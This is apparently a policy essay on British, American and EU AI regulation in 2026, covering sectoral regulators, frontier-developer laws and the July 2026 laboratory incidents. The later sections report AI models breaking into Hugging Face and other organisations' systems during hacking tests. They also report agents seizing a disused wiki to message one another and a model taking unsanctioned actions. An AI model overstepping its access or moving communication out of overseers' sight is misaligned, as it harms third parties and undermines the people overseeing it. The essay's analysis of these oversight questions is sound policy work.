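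Nobody in government seems to have a full picture of what the system leaves out. Finding gaps across the economy was a large part of the purpose of the White Paper's central function. Three years later, in February 2026, the Commons science committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, asked AI minister Narayan whether the government had completed the analysis of regulatory gaps that MPs had requested in 2023. He answered that he had not seen a single review of that kind. His department had looked at online safety, found the gap on chatbots and acted on it, but he could not say whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own fields.

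### One model in a hospital and a bank

The design's strengths are easier to see in the earlier example, where a hospital's note-summarising software and a bank's loan software rely on the same frontier model.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The manufacturer must register the device and hold evidence that it is safe and works as described. An independent body must also certify any device above the lowest risk class before anyone can sell it. If the software's summary leaves out a drug allergy and a patient suffers serious harm, the manufacturer must report it to the agency, which can demand information, warn hospitals and suspend supply. These rules are close to the system of prior approval that Baroness Chakrabarti wanted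 for AI as a whole.

But these duties depend on what the manufacturer intends the product to be used for. If a doctor pastes the same notes into a general chatbot that nobody sells for medical use, the chatbot isn't a medical device and its developer has none of these duties. The hospital is still responsible for the patient's care.

The Financial Conduct Authority regulates the bank's consumer lending. The bank must check that borrowers can afford their loans and, under a rule called the Consumer Duty, act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Authority can make the bank pay for an independent expert to review its software. If the review finds problems, the Authority can restrict the bank's lending, fine it or require it to compensate customers.

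A rejected applicant also has rights under data protection law if software alone made the decision. Narayan told the Joint Committee that the bank must tell the applicant that the decision was automated, let the applicant contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The Information Commissioner enforces these rights. William Malcolm, a director at the Commissioner's office, told the committee that new legislation would let the office compel witnesses and require an outside technical report at the company's expense. If the software treats applicants differently because of their race or sex, the Equality Act lets the Equality and Human Rights Commission examine the data behind it.

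So British law already protects the applicant, while the EU's high-risk duties for loan software don't apply until December 2027. This comparison slightly overstates Britain's advantage, because EU citizens also have older laws on data protection and discrimination. The advantage also depends on the applicant finding the right regulator. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, witnesses told the Joint Committee that overlapping remits confuse people about where to complain.

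The system works less well if the fault lies in the model. The medical regulator can suspend the supplier's device and the financial regulator can restrict the bank, but neither has general authority to make the developer fix the model that both products use. The Information Commissioner has some authority over developers, because data protection law covers personal data used in training. But Malcolm accepted that there were "open questions" about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build.

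Financial law partly addresses this. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability, and financial regulators can then oversee it directly. This power could in principle cover a developer whose model many banks rely on. It would not help the hospital unless health law had an equivalent.

### What the regulators told Parliament

The three regulators at the February hearing complained more about money than about their legal powers, though to different degrees. Ofcom had about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Breeze said it had the resources to meet the challenge and that his main worry was how fast products change. Malcolm said the Information Commissioner's Office could always use more resources but worked within its budget.

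Stephenson's position was much worse. The government set her commission's budget at £17.1 million in 2012, which was then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties, and had kept it there since. She put the loss at 35% over ten years, during which the commission had taken on extra work. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its spending review, but never did so with the commission.

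The shortage matters because rights under the Equality Act are expensive to enforce. Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who could not log in to work because the company's facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, failed to recognise him. His main way of challenging it was to go to court, which he could not have afforded without the commission's help.

The regulators were fairly confident in their powers. Malcolm said his office could intervene wherever organisations failed on basics such as transparency and accountability. Ofcom can impose large fines and can ask a court to order internet providers to block a service, though it had not yet sought such an order. At the time, Ofcom was investigating X over Grok, the chatbot on its platform, and the Information Commissioner's Office was working with Ofcom on the case.

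Breeze couldn't immediately think of anything that all three regulators left uncovered, but he described cases at the edge of Ofcom's remit. The Online Safety Act covers platforms where users share content, search services and pornography providers. A chatbot that did none of these things could fall outside the Act, a gap that ministers were trying to close. Ofcom also has no power over legal misinformation, unless the Act treats that kind as harmful to children. Parliament chose that limit deliberately, so it is weak evidence about whether the bottom-up approach works.

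Stephenson's examples are harder to dismiss. She considered healthcare well regulated and social security much less so. The tax authority had used data matching to look for parents who had left the country while claiming child benefit, but 63% of the parents it flagged had not left permanently. Some had come home across the Irish land border, and others had never boarded their flights. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, had found a similar gap, with no regulator having clear overall responsibility for AI in recruitment, policing, education or much of central government, Computer Weekly reported.

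Regulators have an interest in telling Parliament that their powers are sound and their budgets too small. Their evidence is still useful because they also admitted things that don't help their case, most importantly that none of the three could refuse approval for a new AI product. Malcolm's office comes closest, because organisations must consult it before some high-risk uses of personal data, but it has no veto.

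### What the Joint Committee recommended

The Joint Committee on Human Rights sided with the critics in its report, published on 14 September 2026. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee found that British laws apply to AI mainly when someone uses it, which makes users responsible instead of designers. It also objected that regulators can't test systems before release.

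The report also identified limits in particular laws. The Equality Act covers companies that serve the public but not dealings between businesses, so it may not reach a developer that sells its model to a bank. The Human Rights Act applies only to public authorities, but private companies do nearly all AI development. People harmed by a defective product can claim against its producer without proving carelessness, but this strict liability covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, so a patient harmed by stand-alone software would need another kind of claim.

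The committee wants an AI Bill and a single independent regulator. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026) describes the proposed powers most fully. The regulator would test AI systems, block the launch or order the withdrawal of any that posed an unacceptable risk, and punish companies that ignored its codes of practice. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need its approval first. The regulator could also order a remedy for one person without an expensive court case, which would have helped the Uber Eats driver. Developers of powerful models would have to submit them to the AI Security Institute, and the law would ban developing systems, such as superintelligence, that might escape human control.

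This goes further on approval than the AI Act, which lets a developer release a frontier model without asking the AI Office. It also addresses a loophole in the present rules, which a bank might exploit by having a clerk click "approve" on every decision the software makes and then arguing that a human was involved. The committee wants the law to state that merely having a person in the process isn't enough.

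Ludlam and colleagues object that an AI Act would take a long time to write, and that developers keep updating their products after release. A regulator that approved one version of a model would soon have to decide whether its approval still covered the next. The Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that the challenges AI poses to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". After the report appeared, a government spokesperson pointed to the AI Security Institute as the best-resourced body of its kind in the world, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. But Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, complained that a government that waits and sees in such a fast-moving field will notice the growing risks too late, as TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reports.

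The committee's case is strongest on AI developers, over whom the regulators conceded they had little or no power. It is weaker on uses of AI, where much of what went wrong came from small budgets and uneven coverage. A new regulator with a frozen budget would have the same trouble. Ministers could address that part of the criticism by funding the existing system adequately.

### How the institute lost access to American models

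The government relied on the AI Security Institute to deal with AI developers, and for some time this was a good approach. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations given Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. No law required Anthropic to share them.

Ministers saw no need to change the arrangement. The Labour government had earlier promised to put the institute on a statutory footing and introduce binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. But in February 2026 Narayan told the Joint Committee that the institute's access was unparalleled and that he had seen no reason to think a different design would improve it.

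Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time when it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told MPs in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, but that the institute had still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter and reports that the two companies launched more models on 22 September. According to Politico, the White House had asked them to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them.

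The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an American official who said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had already finished reviewing that model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, though ministers never publicly confirmed a wider loss of access.

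Access returned after about six weeks. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits his lobbying for the change. Narayan cautioned in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

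Critics of voluntary testing usually worry that a company will refuse a test when it becomes inconvenient. In this case a foreign government intervened, and the companies had little reason to defy it for the sake of a British agency. The institute needs the consent of both the companies and that government, and it cannot compel either to give it.

A statute would have helped less than the Joint Committee's proposal suggests. If British law had required Anthropic to submit Mythos 5.1, the company would have faced a British legal duty and a White House request, and it could have satisfied both by keeping the model out of Britain. That would have had some benefit, because Britons would not have used an untested model. But the institute would still have learned nothing about the model, and people abroad could have used it to attack British systems. The law would have given British ministers some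 bargaining power, since American companies want British customers, but Anthropic could still have withheld the model from the institute.

The government has since included another £120 million for the institute in its October budget package, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for people and equipment, which the institute needs to offer companies and the American government something they value. That may be its best protection against another refusal.

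### The October plans and the cyber bill

In a speech, Narayan confirmed the institute's return to testing and promised stronger defences. Two pilot schemes had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government computer systems, and he wanted to extend the work. Officials would also plan how to contain incidents in which AI agents act on their own. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said. The government's existing Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was the obvious place to begin. He said ministers would look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses.

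Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even incident reporting was only under consideration, and the duty to report might fall on the operators of essential services that an AI system had attacked rather than on the company that built the system.

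Her concern about victims follows from the bill's scope. Since 2018 Britain has required critical services to protect their computer systems, and the bill updates those rules and extends them to more IT providers. It would also give technology providers more duties to tell customers about serious incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Such a law is easier to apply to a hospital that suffers an attack than to a developer whose model escapes from a test and attacks the hospital.

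On 19 October, a week after the speech, the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. This partly answered Polo's criticism because ministers had proposed an actual power, though they left the detail to later regulations and consultation with industry.

Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the new clause would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial reason to want stricter rules, but his example is fair. One of his company's agents tried to fetch secrets from its live systems, and the company's defences stopped it. The clause would not apply because no incident followed, although a regulator would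 learn a lot from hearing about such attempts early.

The clause was still vague when MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, and he said he might have to write to her. The clause's effect will therefore depend largely on the regulations. If they require information from developers, the bill will give Britain its first specific power to find out what happened inside a company whose agent got loose. If they cover only operators and their suppliers, the government will still rely on the developer to disclose the cause voluntarily.

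### The American version

The American federal government has reached a similar position. In its March 2026 framework, the White House opposed a new AI regulator and preferred to leave AI to the agencies that already know each field. In the example above, the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews many medical devices before sale, would regulate the hospital's software if it counted as one. The bank would have to follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons or explain how to get them. A lender that could not explain its software's decisions would struggle to comply.

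For the models themselves, the government relies on testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and on the optional review in the June executive order. Neither gives officials a general power to block a release because of a bad test result. The Center can report a danger to the developer, which decides what to do.

American officials, however, have much more leverage over developers than British ones do. No statute backed the September request, yet Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have followed it. Business Standard adds that the administration had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A developer thinking of refusing a voluntary test has much more reason to fear other government action in the US than in Britain.

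This makes American voluntary testing more dependable than the British kind, at least while the White House wants it. It also removes some of the protection a statute would give. A company that receives an informal request may have no clear legal grounds to appeal, and the public can't tell whether officials asked every developer for the same things. A later president could revoke the June order without a vote in Congress, and the testing agreements would then last only as long as both sides wanted them.

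## The case for a narrow law on frontier developers

A government can turn developers' voluntary promises into legal duties without creating a regulator for all AI. Under this third approach, the law binds the few companies that train frontier models, while hospitals, banks and employers keep their existing regulators. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and Congress is considering one. Britain promised one in 2024 but has not produced it yet.

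The main argument for a narrow law is that some of the worst risks arise before any sector is involved. Thieves may copy a model's weights from the developer's servers, or the developer may lose control of the model while its own engineers are using it. At that point no hospital or bank has bought the model, so no sectoral regulator has a reason to examine it. The Tony Blair Institute generally favours Britain's sectoral approach but regards the public-safety risks of highly capable models as a critical gap.

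Supporters also argue that a narrow law spares small firms. The Tony Blair Institute would exempt developers with few resources, partly because the government couldn't supervise them all. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that start-ups might even benefit, because if large developers must by law deal with a model's dangers, smaller companies can build on the model without investigating those dangers themselves.

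### California's SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have put duties on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the American think tank CSIS. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53.

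The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later training the developer adds to an existing model. Most duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

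The law is mainly about "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly as the danger that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

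A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it protects unreleased weights. But the company sets the danger level and chooses the safeguards itself. It can also change them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including models that have no customers yet.

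Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a short report when it releases a new model. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days or, if someone is in imminent danger, to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Short of a catastrophe, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls can count even if nobody is hurt, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

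The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but the Act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

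### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version adopted California's definition of who is covered and much of its text. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

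The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) is stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. A new office in the state's financial regulator can make rules and add reporting requirements. Large developers must register with this office, name their main owners and share its running costs. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the Act has no section on whistleblowers and doesn't require an outside audit. Legislators removed an audit requirement from an early version after what CSIS calls fierce opposition.

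Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reports that it is the first American law to require a yearly independent audit of large AI developers. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also has whistleblower protections like California's and the same reporting deadline and maximum penalties as New York's.

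The audits begin in 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. It can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. However, the auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, so a company that wrote a lax framework and followed it closely could pass.

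### The federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took the idea of an audit further in their draft Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast reported that companies above the $500 million revenue threshold would have had to publish a framework and hire an auditor every six months, and could have owed $1 million per violation for each day they failed to comply. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed the auditors and received incident reports from all frontier developers. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers. Its transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

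The sponsors then moved these provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and changed them considerably. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Every developer above it would have to publish a report on each new model and report incidents within 72 hours. Any theft of weights or loss of control would count as an incident, even if it hurt no one.

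Larger companies would have more duties. A "large" developer is one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It would have to register, pay for a yearly audit, and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill has no whistleblower section.

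Unlike the Illinois auditor, the verifier would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. That test could be permissive. If a verifier simply compared expected values, a model with expected benefits of $50 billion could pass despite a one-in-ten chance of a $100 billion disaster.

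### Which laws would cover one company

Suppose a company called Fernhill trains a general-purpose model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, then uses another 4 × 10²⁵ to improve the model's reasoning. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ crosses the American threshold, though neither stage would alone. Fernhill earned $200 million last year and $350 million over three years, during which it spent $3 billion on AI development. It has no parent company, and it sells the model in all three states and the EU.

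| Law or bill | How it classes Fernhill | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer, but not large | Report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developer, but not large | Report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developer, but not large | Report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours; protect whistleblowers |
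| June 2026 federal draft | Frontier developer, but not large | Report on each new model; report incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Large frontier developer | Framework, yearly audit and registration, as well as reports on models and incidents |
| EU AI Act | Developer of a model presumed to have systemic risk | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model |

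Fernhill would need a safety framework under the FRONTIER Act but not under the state laws, because the states consider only the previous year's revenue. If a company with $20 billion in revenue bought Fernhill, the states would count the buyer's revenue too, and Fernhill would become a large developer. If Fernhill had stopped after the first stage of training, it would have no duties under any of the American laws. The EU's presumption would still apply, because 8 × 10²⁵ is eight times the EU threshold.

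The company that builds hospital software on Fernhill's model is not a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York's law leaves out companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them.

### Britain's missing bill

According to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*, Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build frontier models. The new government repeated the promise in the King's Speech that July. Press reports at the time suggested that the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and give the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, more independence. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026), a draft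 was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024 and a consultation was expected in late 2025, but neither appeared. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, either.

Several things seem to have stalled the bill. City AM reports that the government was eager to present Britain as a centre of innovation and found legislation politically difficult. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, left the post in September 2025 without publishing a consultation. Voluntary testing was working well, so ministers saw little urgency. American politics probably mattered too, because the White House had turned against AI regulation and a British law would have applied mostly to American companies.

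While the bill still looked likely, the Tony Blair Institute proposed a short statute that would put risk-management and reporting duties on well-resourced developers. Officials would set thresholds and testing methods separately, so they could update them without a new Act. The AI Safety Institute would develop tests and advise regulators but would not enforce the law, because developers might cooperate less with a regulator. Ministers might hold enforcement powers at first. The contributors disagreed about how soon Britain would need a new regulator for frontier AI.

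In a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Caputo and colleagues focused on the fact that most developers are abroad. They proposed that Britain accept credible safety assurances from foreign authorities where it can and keep the power to act directly in an emergency. The law would cover any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. They also suggested encouraging developers of open-weight models to take part by offering them free safety evaluations.

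The Oxford plan depends on foreign authorities being willing to share what they know. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to keep new models from British testers, and its own tests are partly classified. Under the plan, Britain would therefore have had little basis for judging an American assurance. Ministers could still have used the emergency power to keep a dangerous product out of the country.

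### Thresholds that go out of date

A threshold based on a fixed number of operations can become outdated. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross 10²⁶ operations, including some well behind the frontier, and the law will no longer be narrow. As training methods improve, developers will also be able to build dangerous models that fall below the threshold and outside the law. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

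California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could change the thresholds themselves, but only by raising them. They could exempt companies that had fallen behind the frontier but could not extend the law to a small, dangerous model. The European Commission can cover such a model by designating it individually. Congress could add the same power to the FRONTIER Act and still exempt nearly all small developers.

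Financial thresholds have a similar weakness. The bill's two upper tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would be in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a framework. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that tying the duties to large investments in AI lets smaller innovators build new technology instead of dealing with red tape, but such a laboratory would hardly be a small firm.

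### Disclosure and the power to stop a release

None of the three state laws lets officials block a model because it is dangerous. If a developer with $20 billion in revenue ignored its own framework, California could fine it up to $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of that revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. CSIS finds that the strictest state bills failed, while those that resembled companies' existing practices became law.

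Requiring publication still helps the public, because a company that used to be free to drop its framework quietly must now explain the change, and it breaks the law if it misleads people about catastrophic risk. Employees with whistleblower protection can tell the authorities when the company's account is false. These rules work best on a company that cares about its reputation, and they can't stop one that openly decides to accept a high risk.

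The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that appeared to present an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would last at most 45 days, and the company would normally get a chance to fix the problem beforehand. A longer order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. The company could ask for a hearing and then challenge the longer order in court. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison.

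This would be an emergency power, and developers would not need permission for an ordinary release. To use it, the Secretary would have to find out about the danger in time. A very large developer's verifier would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk, but smaller developers would have no such verifier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) notes that this power would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on these grounds. This limit would give developers some protection from informal government pressure.

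### Harms that fall between the two layers

A narrow law and a set of sectoral regulators can still leave a gap. Suppose a flaw in Fernhill's model makes hospital software omit drug allergies from patient summaries, and 60 patients in 60 hospitals suffer serious harm. The number of injuries exceeds SB 53's threshold of 50, but the law would not treat the flaw as a catastrophic risk because it doesn't involve help with a weapon, a crime committed by an AI system or an escape from human control. The medical regulator could suspend the software, but it might have no power to make Fernhill fix the model.

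The Tony Blair Institute partly anticipated this. It wanted the AI Safety Institute to share its findings about models with sectoral regulators, and it thought a narrow bill was justified only if the government also gave those regulators more money and set out how it would close known gaps. Better information would help the medical regulator warn hospitals, but someone would still need the power to make the developer act. Legislators could require frontier developers to correct serious flaws and tell business customers about them. The law would then cover more kinds of harm while still applying to the same few companies.

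### Critics who want more, and critics who want less

Some campaigners want to ban the most powerful systems because they think rules on how companies develop them are not enough. In September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to prohibit AI that could seriously damage Britain's security by overriding human authorities. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a similar American proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The British bill is unlikely to pass without government support. But to enforce such a ban, a government would first need to know what developers were training, and the reports that a narrow law requires would help it find out.

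Other critics doubt that a new law is necessary, since the main developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. California's legislature acknowledged the voluntary frameworks in SB 53 but found that some companies' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. The law should add little burden for a developer that already has a good framework, and makes it harder for that developer to lower its standards later.

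Outside audits are more expensive and intrusive. Industry resisted the June draft's audit and data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replies that the FRONTIER Act is flexible because it leaves technical standards out of the statute and has licensed verifiers judge each company's framework. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, adds that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of any that did poor work.

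Competition could also weaken verification, because each developer would choose its own verifier and a verifier might win business by being lenient. The bill has rules against conflicts of interest and requires a yearly official report on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. But it would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct. A careless verifier would have little to fear except losing its licence, and the government might not discover the carelessness until after a disaster.

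## Who could act on the July 2026 laboratory incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. No hospital or bank was using the models in those tests, so the incidents show whether a government can hold a developer responsible for something that goes wrong in its own laboratory.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The announcement prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations,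 beginning in April. Two of the three hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

### The EU and the exemption for testing

European Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told them about the incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It is less clear whether the companies had to do so.

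The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the reporting duty because the test was internal and the model unreleased. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, replies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had to secure it and report serious incidents. Both may be right, since the test involved a released model and an unreleased one.

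OpenAI may have accepted that it had a duty. An earlier story linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the company as notifying the EU of the hack under the AI Act. OpenAI also filed a report on a separate incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the takeover happened in the spring and that the Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived. The arrival date matters because developers must report serious incidents without undue delay.

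The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, and in October Henna Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the requests to the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the Office had already found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that the Office wrote only after Virkkunen met its scientific advisers on 9 October. She was more probably talking about the August letters, because she listed the subjects they covered: security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

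Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. A Commission official accepted that the AI Office wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

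This makes sense as policy, but the Act's text supports it less clearly. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out that the exemption does not cover testing under real-world conditions. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and an accident does not fit that description well.

The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. A new test of a model already on sale isn't a pre-release test, and its developer must reduce systemic risks from the model's development as well as its use. OpenAI could reply that it had never sold the version it tested, which lacked the usual safeguards.

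The prototype is a harder case because the Act's preamble says that the duties on models shouldn't apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could therefore keep its most capable model for its own engineers and argue that it had almost no duties under the Act for that model. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports Virkkunen's position that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the Commission fines a developer over an escaped prototype, the EU's courts will probably have to decide whether the duties applied.

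The companies could also challenge a fine for conduct before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, and both disclosures came before that date. This wouldn't stop the Commission from demanding information now. By 11 October it was reviewing companies' replies and had announced no breach or penalty.

### Britain's limited reach

No British regulator has a general power to question a foreign developer about a laboratory test. The Information Commissioner comes closest, and can order a company to provide information under the Data Protection Act 2018 and fine one that refuses up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law can apply to an American company that has a British office or sells to people in Britain. But the Commissioner would have to show that a break-in involved personal data and that the company handled the data in connection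 with its British business. A test that reached a database of strangers' records might not meet the second condition.

Such cases can also take years. The Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it found that British data protection law did not apply, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025.

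Ofcom can demand information from foreign companies under the Online Safety Act, but only for its work on online safety, which doesn't cover a break-in from a test environment. The medical and financial regulators could question a British hospital or bank that was attacked, but not normally the developer whose model carried out the attack.

The AI Security Institute can't compel answers, and it had a similar accident itself. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during a test in which the institute had given it live internet access. If Britain made the institute responsible for investigating accidents, the institute would sometimes have to investigate itself. Küsters prefers the example of aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and commercial flights.

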